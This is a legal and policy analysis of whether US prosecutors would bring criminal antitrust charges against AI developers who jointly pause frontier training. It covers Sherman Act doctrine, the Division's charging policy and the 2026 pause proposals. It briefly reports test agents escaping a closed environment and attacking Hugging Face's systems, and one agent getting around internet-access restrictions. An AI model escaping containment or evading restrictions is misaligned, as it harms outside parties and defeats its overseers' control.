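# Would the US Justice Department Criminally Prosecute AI Developers for a Joint Safety Pause?

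## What a criminal antitrust case requires and when the Division brings one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal antitrust law passed in 1890, forbids agreements in restraint of trade and makes some limits on competition a felony. Some people who fear the dangers of advanced AI want its developers to agree to stop or slow frontier training, which means training models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. Because these developers are rivals, a joint halt or pause would limit competition between them whatever its purpose. Whether the US Justice Department would charge the developers or their executives depends partly on what the crime consists of and partly on which cases prosecutors choose to bring.

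Prosecutors can choose between civil and criminal proceedings because the same provision covers both. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of interstate or foreign trade and makes it a felony to enter into one, with no narrower definition for criminal cases. If the government thinks an agreement is unlawful, it can ask a civil court to order the companies to end it, or it can prosecute them for it. Private parties who lose money can sue for three times their damages but cannot bring criminal charges.

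In practice, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division decides whether to bring a criminal antitrust case. Under *Policy and Organization*, a chapter of the Justice Manual (the handbook for federal prosecutors), the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Division supervises every federal antitrust case, and a local US attorney needs that official's approval before prosecuting one. The Federal Trade Commission, which shares civil antitrust work with the Division, has no jurisdiction over criminal conduct. A change in the Division's views or its officials can therefore change the risk of prosecution for all AI developers.

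### Penalties, time limits and juries

A company faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, the Justice Manual's chapter on the Sherman Act and related laws. A court can exceed those limits and impose a fine of twice the offenders' gain or twice their victims' loss. In *Criminal Price-Fixing Prosecutions*, teaching slides for Georgetown University's law school, Dale Collins (2026) notes that prosecutors use this alternative almost only against organizations, often members of large international cartels. The largest fine he lists is $925 million, imposed on Citicorp in 2017 in a case about currency rates.

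The alternative fine would be hard to apply to a joint halt. Under the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Southern Union v. United States*, a jury must find the amount of the gain or loss beyond a reasonable doubt. Developers who stopped training would save the cost of computing but lose sales of the models they did not build, and their customers' losses would be hard to estimate. A judge may also refuse the alternative fine if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. The likelier maximum for each company is therefore $100 million, which the largest technology firms could absorb, so prison is the greater threat.

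Until 1974, a violation of the Act was a misdemeanor with a maximum of one year in prison. Congress then made it a felony with a maximum of three years, and in 2004 raised the maximum to ten. Criminal cases from the 1930s and 1960s are therefore an imperfect guide to modern charging decisions, because the penalties prosecutors could seek were much lighter.

Prosecutors have five years to file an indictment. As Collins explains, courts treat a conspiracy as a continuing offense, and the five years restart with each act that carries the agreement forward. If developers agreed to halt training for two years and kept to it, the Division could charge them until roughly seven years after they signed, perhaps under a different administration. To withdraw early, a company would have to tell the others and stop cooperating with them, or confess to the authorities, because quietly resuming training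 would not by itself count as withdrawal.

An individual can be tried for a felony only if a grand jury indicts them or they waive the right to an indictment. A grand jury is a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private and must find probable cause to indict. Companies do not have this right, on the theory that they cannot go to prison, but the Division indicts them anyway. No court reviews the grand jury's finding of probable cause. Criminal procedure also has no equivalent of summary judgment, which lets a judge end a civil case before trial for lack of evidence. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss an indictment that does not describe a crime, but the judge must assume the allegations are true when deciding.

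AI developers could therefore argue before trial that a safety halt, even as the government describes it, is not one of the agreements that courts condemn automatically. They would have to wait until trial to make arguments about facts, such as how dangerous the next models would have been. If courts do condemn such a halt automatically, the jury may never hear those arguments.

### The per se rule, the rule of reason and ancillary restraints

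Read literally, Section 1 would forbid most commerce, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that Section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints, and courts have since developed several ways to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, certain agreements between competitors are illegal regardless of justification and without proof of harm. If two competing bakeries agree to charge at least five dollars for a loaf, they break the law by making the agreement. They cannot defend it by arguing that five dollars is a fair price or that the extra money pays for better flour.

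The ordinary test is the rule of reason, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Suppose a bicycle maker promises one shop in each town that no other shop there will carry its bicycles. Customers can no longer get competing offers on those bicycles from two local shops. But the shop now has a reason to train mechanics and stock spare parts, and the brand may compete better against other brands. A court would look at the market before deciding whether the agreement is legal. Courts also use an intermediate test, the "quick look", in which they presume harm and let the defendants rebut the presumption.

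The doctrine of ancillary restraints moves some agreements between competitors from the per se rule to the rule of reason. For example, two dentists might open a practice together and each promise not to treat patients outside it. The promise limits competition between them, but without it either could use the shared rooms and staff while sending the best-paying patients elsewhere. Because the promise is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint activity, a court judges it under the rule of reason. If two dentists with separate practices agreed not to take each other's patients, their agreement would be a naked restraint, a limit on competition that serves no wider productive cooperation. Courts would likewise treat a halt that was part of a real joint project between AI developers differently from a bare promise to stop.

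Under the per se rule, the judge in a criminal trial instructs the jurors that an agreement of the kind in the indictment is unreasonable as a matter of law, leaving them to decide whether the defendants made it. Defendants have argued for decades that this violates the Sixth Amendment by taking an element of the crime away from the jury. Collins reports that the lower courts have consistently rejected the argument and that the Supreme Court has declined to hear it, most recently in 2022, in the case of Christopher Lischewski, a former head of the tuna company Bumble Bee who had been convicted of price fixing.

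Another constitutional objection is that the Sherman Act is too vague to support prison sentences outside familiar offenses such as ordinary price fixing. In Antitrust Chronicle's *White Collar Defense* (2023), Roxann Henry argued that the Division's newer criminal initiatives were likely to bring that objection before the Supreme Court, which would probably then end criminal antitrust enforcement altogether. That is a bold forecast from one contributor, and the Court has so far shown little interest in the subject. Still, the objection is stronger the less a case resembles ordinary price fixing, and the Division would be risking its whole criminal program. Prosecutors also know that appeals courts can narrow the rule without ending criminal enforcement. Steiner and O'Rourke (2025), in *USA*, recount that the Fourth Circuit reversed a bid-rigging conviction in *United States v. Brewbaker*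 in 2023 because the companies also had a supplier relationship, and that the Supreme Court let the decision stand.

### What prosecutors must prove

The government has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendants made an agreement, that each knowingly joined it, that it restrained trade unreasonably, and that it concerned interstate or foreign commerce. The last element would be easy to prove for AI models that companies sell across the country.

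An agreement need not be formal, or even spoken. The Supreme Court usually describes it as a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and prosecutors can prove either through circumstantial evidence. The agreement is itself the offense, so the government does not have to show that anyone acted on it. Section 1 does not cover a decision that a company makes by itself. A developer that stops training because its own staff think the next model is too dangerous has not made an agreement, and neither has a parent company that orders its wholly owned subsidiary to stop.

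Under *United States v. Wise*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision, executives can be prosecuted for their company's agreement if they authorize it, order it or help carry it out. That would clearly include a chief executive who negotiated a pause. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, does not hold supervisors liable merely for knowing what subordinates were doing and failing to stop them.

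An agreement to stop training is almost certainly a "restraint." Collins lists promises that count as restraints, including promises not to make or sell more than a set number of units and promises not to engage in certain research and development. But the list also includes exclusive dealing and promises between business partners, which are often lawful. Legality depends on whether the restraint is unreasonable, which in a criminal case means, in practice, whether the per se rule applies.

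The leading decision on criminal intent is *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). Makers of gypsum board (drywall) had phoned one another to check the prices they were quoting to particular customers. They said they did this to comply with another statute, which restricts price discrimination but lets a seller match a rival's lower offer in good faith. The trial judge told the jurors that if the calls had the effect of raising or stabilizing prices, the law presumed that the companies intended that effect. The Supreme Court rejected this instruction and held that intent is an element of the crime, which a jury must find from the evidence. One reason was that the Sherman Act does not always clearly separate lawful from unlawful business conduct.

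The Court still set a fairly low standard. Prosecutors must show that defendants acted "with knowledge that the proscribed effects would most likely follow". They need not show that the defendants wanted those effects or knew they were committing a crime. A civil case requires even less, since either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect is enough.

Lower courts soon limited *Gypsum* to ambiguous conduct such as exchanging price information, which is not illegal per se. The Third Circuit in *United States v. Gillen* (1979) and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Koppers* (1981) held that in a per se case the government has to prove only that the defendant meant to join the agreement. They reasoned that if jurors had to ask what effects the defendants foresaw, defendants could introduce evidence that they expected good effects, and the trial would become the inquiry into reasonableness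 that the per se rule exists to prevent.

The Division takes the same view. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, the acting deputy who leads the Division's criminal enforcement, described the Sherman Act as a general intent crime, meaning the government must prove that the conduct was intentional but not that the defendant knew it was criminal. He concluded that a lawyer's approval is no defense, and cited a March 2026 non-prosecution agreement in which the Division recorded that a company's legal advice had been clearly wrong and did not excuse the company. He conceded that consulting counsel in good faith beforehand bears on how the Division uses its discretion. The March case supports both points, since the Division rejected the advice as a defense but still did not prosecute.

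If the per se rule covers a joint halt, prosecutors would have to show only that the executives knowingly agreed to stop, which the executives would probably have announced themselves. Their belief that they were protecting the public would not negate intent. If the rule of reason applies, prosecutors would have to meet the full intent requirement of *Gypsum*, and executives could argue that they expected safer models and continued competition in everything else. That would be a serious defense, but they may never need it because the Division generally does not bring criminal cases under the rule of reason.

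### The written charging policy

The Justice Manual's chapter on the antitrust statutes puts that practice in writing. Under a passage last updated in April 2022, the Department "in general" reserves criminal prosecution under Section 1 for per se unlawful restraints among competitors, such as price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation. The policy allows exceptions and the examples are not exhaustive, so it does not guarantee that the Department will prosecute only these kinds of agreements.

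The Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, the next chapter of the Justice Manual, covers the opening of investigations. Before a preliminary inquiry, the Division considers whether it has reason to believe that someone has violated the law, how much commerce is at stake, whether it would interfere with another agency's work, and whether the matter fits its priorities. Before going to a grand jury, it also considers whether it would be likely to prosecute if the evidence confirmed the suspicion. A joint halt by the leading developers would easily involve enough commerce. The harder question would be whether the Division was likely to prosecute, which it would have to consider before compelling anyone to testify.

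An older policy gave reasons for holding back even when conduct looked like a per se violation. R. Hewitt Pate, then head of the Division, set them out in a speech of August 2003, and Collins still taught them in January 2026 as the Department's exceptions to criminal prosecution:

- the case law is unsettled or uncertain;
- the case presents truly novel issues of law or fact;
- past decisions by prosecutors may reasonably have caused confusion;
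- clear evidence shows that the people under investigation were not aware of the consequences of their action, or did not appreciate them.

Collins also uses Pate's speech to describe the "hard core" violations that prosecutors do charge. These involve clandestine activity, concealment, and perpetrators who clearly knew that their behavior was wrongful.

It is unclear whether the four exceptions are still policy. They do not appear in the Justice Manual's current antitrust chapters. They would have belonged in the *Division Manual*, a separate and much longer internal handbook. In 2020 the Department of Justice had the full *Division Manual* online, with a warning that it created no rights enforceable in court. By 2025 the Department had replaced the text with a notice that the manual was under revision. The Justice Manual prevails over earlier Department statements where the two conflict,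 but its policy of "in general" prosecuting per se offenses does not conflict with a list of exceptions. Most likely, prosecutors still follow the four exceptions out of habit, and defense lawyers will cite them to officials who are free to disregard them.

These exceptions would suit a joint halt fairly well. An agreement among AI developers to stop training for safety would be novel almost by definition, and the law on it would be unsettled. Past decisions could reasonably have confused the developers if the Division had responded to comparable agreements with civil suits or not at all. The exception for people who did not appreciate the consequences fits badly, because large companies take legal advice and would know what they were giving up. A halt that the developers announced publicly, with their reasons, would also lack the secrecy and concealment that Pate described. None of these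 considerations is an element of the crime, however, and price fixing is criminal even when done openly. Openness would spare the Division the work of detection, for which it normally relies on whistleblowers and on its offer of leniency to the first company that confesses.

Counsel for the developers would have a chance to make these points before any indictment. Under the Justice Manual, the Division generally grants a target a meeting with its staff if the target's lawyers have engaged with the investigation, although no target has a right to one. The Division invites arguments about policy as well as fact and law, and its senior criminal officials may also hear counsel, particularly where a case raises a significant issue of policy or law. If the Division remained unpersuaded, other policies in the same chapter would be unfavorable to the developers. The Division gives priority to charging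 high-level officers, typically seeks prison terms, and considers antitrust offenses serious enough that a culpable company that will not settle should usually expect an indictment.

### Output restrictions in the definitions of a hardcore cartel

Official definitions of hardcore cartels, the worst antitrust offenses, differ in how they treat agreements to restrict output, which bears directly on a halt. In their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission listed agreements to fix output, along with price fixing, bid rigging and market division, among those that courts had held illegal per se. They also noted that the Department prosecutes hardcore cartels criminally. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, also includes output restrictions and quotas in the definition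 of a hardcore cartel that it recommends to governments.

Glad gave a shorter list in 2026. The agreements between rivals that he described as criminal were price fixing, market allocation and bid rigging. The Justice Manual lists the same three offenses, and the Division's primer on antitrust crimes adds only monopolization. The two agencies have withdrawn the guidelines of 2000, and the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Accomplishments* lists the withdrawal among the Division's achievements up to January 2025.

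The omission changes little as a matter of law. Withdrawing guidelines does not overturn precedent, and courts have long treated limits on output as a way of fixing prices, because scarcity raises them. In *Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 gasoline case, the Supreme Court defined price fixing to include any combination formed for the purpose and with the effect of raising or stabilizing a price. The shorter lists are better evidence of what prosecutors have in mind when they think of a crime. Glad was speaking about pricing software, and the only AI companies in his examples were those whose models might help other businesses collude on price. He also told the lawyers present, "We are not looking for edge cases." A safety halt would be one, although an official can say that sincerely and still come to see a particular agreement as clearly criminal.

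### The cases that the Division files

The latest official counts come from the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. It is a funding request, so the Division has a strong incentive to present its work favorably. Counts for earlier years come from the Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics*. The 2025 count of five companies is the total of 34 defendants minus the 29 individuals.

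| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Individuals charged | Companies charged | Fines and penalties | People sentenced to prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 22 | 11 | $634.0 million | 7 |
| 2021 | 25 | 29 | 14 | $151.3 million | 0 |
| 2022 | 18 | 31 | 9 | $2.0 million | 2 |
| 2023 | 9 | 22 | 2 | $267.3 million | 21 |
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | 5 | $10.6 million | 5 |
| 2025 | 27 | 29 | 5 | over $6 million, with restitution | 13 |

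The program is small and has shrunk. In fiscal 2015 the Division filed 60 cases against 66 individuals and 20 companies. Prison terms are usually far below the ten-year maximum. Five people received them in 2024, with an average of 150 days, and 21 people did in 2023, with an average of 447 days.

The fine figures call for some caution, because one or two large settlements can account for most of a year's total and the official sources disagree. For 2017, the workload table has $2.79 billion, while the Department of Justice's *Total Criminal Fines & Penalties* has $67 million. The workload table counts a fine when a court imposes it and leaves out sums that defendants have agreed to pay but courts have not yet ordered, which may explain some of the gap. The 2025 figure of $6 million is even harder to explain. According to the budget submission, it includes the largest penalty ever for a purely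 domestic cartel, yet the Division's list of accomplishments shows more than $255 million from two drug makers, Teva and Glenmark, before the end of January 2025.

The Division usually wins the criminal cases it files, and its record is much better with established legal theories than with new ones. By its own count, it won 239 criminal cases and lost 15 over the ten years to 2024. Eight of the losses came in 2022 and 2023, when it tried *DaVita* and several other cases over agreements between employers. In those cases, it sought to extend criminal enforcement to conduct it had previously handled through civil suits.

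Most of the Division's recent criminal cases have little to do with research. The budget submission lists guilty pleas, verdicts and prison sentences from investigations into wildfire services in Idaho, school sports equipment, asphalt paving in Michigan, roofing in Florida, steel in Puerto Rico, fuel for Navy ships and auctions of used cars. Bid rigging and fraud against public buyers recur. The Division's labels for convictions from December 2021 to January 2025 include price fixing, market allocation, wage fixing, bribery and obstruction. None of the entries mentions an agreement to limit output or research, though some give only an industry. In February 2026 the Division had more than 180 criminal investigations open, and it highlighted agriculture, labor, healthcare, government procurement and pharmaceuticals. It mentioned artificial intelligence in its account of civil work.

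The sparse record does not rule out a new kind of criminal case. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization, also carries criminal penalties. The Division went about half a century without using them, then revived them this decade against contractors in highway work and firefighting services. Those cases involved bidding for public contracts, where prosecutors already knew the type of conduct well, but they show that the Division may prosecute under a provision it has not used for decades.

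The counts also omit the decisions most relevant to a joint halt, those in which the Division examined an agreement and chose not to prosecute. The workload table records 57 grand jury investigations closed in 2024 and 291 over ten years, but not their subjects, why they were closed, or whether charges came first. Dividing cases by investigations would not show how often the Division declines to prosecute, because a single investigation can produce many cases or none. If prosecutors examined a pause among AI developers and decided not to bring charges, the tables would show one more closed grand jury investigation, or nothing if the matter ended as a preliminary inquiry.

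## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the official response

The Antitrust Division has not had to decide whether to prosecute a joint halt, because no frontier developers have publicly agreed to one. But in 2026 several of their leaders called for slower development, and the head of Anthropic wrote that some kinds of coordination might need a waiver of antitrust law. Federal officials offered meetings and talked about guidance, but showed little enthusiasm for an exemption.

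### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic did not claim that any system could do this yet, but it warned that rare faults in today's models could compound as those models built later ones, until people lost control of them. It therefore wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping frontier development.

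Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's central sentence, in which the company wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. This is a conditional prediction. Anthropic did not promise to stop, set a date or name the rivals whose cooperation it wanted.

It was more specific about what a useful pause would need. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that this creates a legal difficulty, because commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defectors make a pause work but are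 also the best proof that competitors made an agreement.

Anthropic saw little value in stopping alone. A pause by one company would change which company was ahead, and a slowdown that let less cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. The record so far supports that view. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none of them could be confident the others would follow. Pausing alone is the safest option legally, since antitrust law leaves a company free to stop by itself, but Anthropic considers it the least useful kind of pause.

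### Amodei's three steps

The argument became more urgent in July, when OpenAI lost control of AI agents during a test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident as a reason to slow AI development in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". His other reason was that developers were already using AI to build more capable AI faster, and safety research was not keeping up.

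Amodei wanted companies to spend enough time testing and securing their most capable models before releasing them or using them to train successors. He set out three steps toward that and did not call for a moratorium.

Under the first step, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. They would check that staff followed safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and assess how the models behaved. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who sit inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Holland & Knight notes that it requires no coordination between competitors.

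The second step does require coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on development. Holland & Knight describes one possible limit. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities without help at a certain rate of success, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. The third step, which he acknowledged would be the hardest, would extend coordination to nondemocratic governments, with international inspections.

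Amodei recognized the antitrust problem with the second step. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", and in a footnote he mentioned government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions". A waiver would remove some or all of the legal risk, depending on who granted it and what it covered. With mediation, an official would take part in the talks, but the antitrust statute would still apply to whatever the companies agreed. Informal government approval has been a weak defense, as the gasoline convictions in the next section show.

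Reports differ on how broad an exemption the industry wants. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety measures. It also reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies, who suspect the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Both accounts could be accurate, since Amodei may want less than the industry as a whole. The difference matters for a joint halt because a waiver for common testing standards might not cover a promise to stop training.

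*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the call for an exemption as a ruse. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies were trying to keep competitors out.

Asking for an exemption could affect a later prosecution, although the request is not evidence of a crime. Executives who asked for an exemption, did not get one and then signed a joint pause agreement anyway would struggle to rely on Pate's exception for people who did not appreciate the consequences. They could still cite their openness with the government.

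### Public support, separate pauses and mutual commitments

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's call the same day. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

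Musk's post does not commit his company to anything. Altman's pledge goes further, and because he presented it as matching a rival's, a prosecutor might describe it as part of an understanding between the two companies. But that understanding would cover inspection. Each company could admit evaluators and still train the largest models it could afford, so the pledge does not limit output.

The companies' own pauses in 2026 also differed from a joint halt. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. Axios reported in August that the pause had lasted two weeks and that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security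 efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Those pauses came before Amodei's essay, so they cannot have been a response to it. OpenAI announced another in late September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was halting other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. A developer that has just lost control of its agents has an obvious reason to pause independently. To bring a Section 1 case over such pauses, prosecutors would need evidence that the companies decided together, such as messages in which one made its pause depend on another's.

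Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) notes a class action, filed on September 18, in which subscribers allege that leading developers coordinated to slow AI. The public statements alone do not establish coordination. They show that three chief executives favored a slower pace, two companies accepted outside evaluators, and individual companies temporarily stopped some of their work. They contain no promise from one company to a rival to stop training.

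### A scheme for pausing after failed tests

The most developed design for a coordinated pause comes from two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Pauses under their scheme begin when a model fails a safety test, instead of on a date that the companies choose in advance. As Felstead describes it, the scheme has five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
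2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause development of similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the participants have defined.

Suppose a test shows that one company's new model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and the company stops developing it. A second company, which is training a model of similar size and design, hears of the result and stops too, although its own model has not failed any test. Both resume when they can show, for example, that their models reliably refuse to carry out such attacks and that the safeguards are hard to remove.

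The first two steps raise little antitrust concern if each company acts independently. The third step creates most of the legal exposure, because a failure at one company reduces another company's output. The fifth can add to that exposure if the participants agree on the conditions for resuming, since none could then return to the market early on its own judgment.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, with different degrees of commitment. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In another, the developers sign a formal agreement to pause. In an intermediate version, each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds little antitrust risk in purely voluntary pauses and much more in a formal agreement. He considers the shared auditor more defensible than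 a formal agreement, but warns that the arrangement would still work like a restraint agreed between competitors.

### Four forms of pause

The prospects for prosecution depend on which kind of pause the developers adopt. Later sections test four forms against past cases:

- Form A consists of parallel public pledges with no mutual commitment. Each developer announces the conditions under which it would pause, and remains free to change its mind.
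- Form B consists of separate contracts with one shared auditor, whose findings trigger pauses. The developers sign nothing with one another, but a finding about one company's model can require the others to stop.
- Form C is a signed, verified halt above a set level of training compute, the total amount of computation that goes into training a model. The developers promise one another that they will not exceed the limit, and inspectors check that they comply.
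- Form D is form C with hidden terms on prices, customers or release dates. The companies publish the safety agreement and conceal the rest.

Anthropic's June statement is close to form A, since it announced a condition without binding the company. The essay's ultimate aim, a pause that several developers join and verify, would be more like form C. Amodei's second step could be either form B or form C, depending on whether the companies made their promises to an auditor or to each other. The government could mediate in either case.

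The boundary between forms A and C is less clear than their definitions suggest. An agreement under Section 1 can be unspoken, so public pledges could be evidence of one. If three developers each announced that they would stop when the other two did, and all three stopped in the same week, prosecutors could argue that the announcements amounted to an offer and acceptance. The developers would answer that each had merely reacted to what it saw its rivals do. A jury would probably decide which account to believe based on the developers' private messages and meetings.

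Form B has a similar weakness. Not having a contract with each other would help the developers only if they had also not reached an understanding through the auditor. Each company would presumably sign because it expected its main rivals to sign on the same terms, and a prosecutor could present the auditor as the hub of a single conspiracy. But the auditor would do real work, and its technical findings would give each pause a reason unrelated to profit.

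Under form C, developers could still sell their existing models and train smaller ones. They would limit only the supply of larger new models, but they compete most intensely over those. Lawyers disagree about whether a criminal court would automatically condemn such a promise under the per se rule, as a later section discusses. Form D is much simpler, because secret terms on prices or customers would be ordinary collusion even if they were attached to a safety agreement. Felstead warns that any protection for safety cooperation must not become cover for such collusion.

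### What Justice Department officials have said

Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, who has run the Antitrust Division since the summer, has made the clearest statements so far. At an event in New York in September, he suggested that existing antitrust law left enough room for companies to coordinate on safety, according to an analysis on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. He said that if anyone at a frontier developer wanted to raise a concern with the Department, "they would get a meeting". Bloomberg reported that the Department was considering antitrust guidance on AI safety.

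Woodward alluded to a precedent, a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity from the Department and the FTC. Companies had worried that warning their competitors about hackers might look like collusion. The agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information, such as the signature of a known threat or a defense against it, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished these exchanges from ones about prices, output, costs or business plans.

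A similar statement about AI would help developers warn each other about a dangerous flaw or a method of misuse, but it would help much less with a joint pause. The Mondaq analysis places discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to an antitrust violation, because they concern what companies make and when they sell it. The 2014 statement worked by keeping such subjects out of companies' discussions, but a pause would be an agreement about them.

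Other official remarks have been noncommittal. On September 17, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Omeed Assefi, then the Division's acting head, was similarly noncommittal in April, after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him as open to "creative solutions" but committed to "cracking down on unlawful collaborations". He would not comment on the three companies' work, except to say that the Division monitored the field.

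Former officials have been more definite. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Division under President Biden, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. He also said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. An enforcer might similarly answer the case for a pause by arguing that an agreement to stop is unnecessary if each company can make its own product safe. Anthropic would reply that a company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful rival.

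None of the current officials has publicly threatened to prosecute a joint halt or promised not to. Woodward's offer of a meeting is encouraging for companies that want advice, but anything they learned there would be informal. A stronger option is a business review letter, in which the Division states whether it currently intends to challenge proposed conduct. Developers could, for example, describe an arrangement with a shared auditor and ask for a letter before signing any contracts.

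Many antitrust specialists favor that approach. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and several suggested business review letters. One recalled that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber did not name the contributors or count their votes, so the paper is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of how many lawyers share them.

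The Department and the FTC are already working on broader guidelines for collaboration among competitors. In February they opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the 2000 guidelines, which they had withdrawn. Aicentral's newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the comment period closed in May and no replacement followed. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for safety work among AI developers. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked experts what the new version should address. In mid-November, contributors to the Chamber's AI discussion still described guidance as something the agencies might provide.

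New guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who could sue over conduct that the federal agencies had decided to tolerate. It would be more useful against criminal prosecution, because neither group can prosecute under the Sherman Act. But that protection might not last. The agencies withdrew the previous guidelines after 24 years, and a later administration could withdraw new ones before the time limit for prosecuting an earlier agreement had expired.

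No criminal antitrust inquiry into AI developers over a pause has been publicly reported, but grand juries work in secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. The Division's recent criminal work also suggests that there is none. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), which covers the third quarter, describes a jury conviction for bid rigging and a guilty plea from an investigation into the artificial insemination of cattle. Glad's remarks about technology in that quarter again concerned pricing software.

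### Who would make the decision

The Division has had three leaders in 2026. Gail Slater lost her job in February after clashing with then attorney general Pam Bondi and Bondi's deputy, Todd Blanche, according to CBS News' *Conservative tech critic seen as leading candidate to oversee DOJ's antitrust division*. Semafor reported that lobbyists had appealed to officials above Slater's team to end the Division's case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. Assefi became acting head after Slater and left at the end of June for family reasons, as he had long planned. Woodward then took direct control without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

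On July 21, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub, a law professor and the general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission, for the permanent post. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Nominates FCC Lawyer Adam Candeub to Head Antitrust Division at Justice* (2026) describes him as a critic of the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post and of large technology companies, which he accuses of impeding free speech online. That record suggests little sympathy for the biggest developers, but it does not show what he thinks about safety agreements or criminal charges.

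*Trump's Antitrust Pick Advances Amid Independence Worries* (Bublé, 2026) reported that the nomination went to the full Senate on September 24 despite Democratic concerns about the agency's independence. The Senate had not confirmed the nominee by November 24, when the law firm Skadden posted its third-quarter review, *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). Until the Senate confirms him, the official who has offered developers a meeting also has the main say over whether to prosecute them.

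Woodward would probably keep some influence even after a confirmation, because he also helps lead the new Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates the Department's AI cases. Blanche, now the attorney general, created it in a memorandum of October 13, and the Department announced it on November 5. The name follows an executive order of September 29, under which federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in many official documents. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, Woodward and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, co-chair the task force as Blanche's designees, and the Antitrust Division is one of eight components that send a representative.

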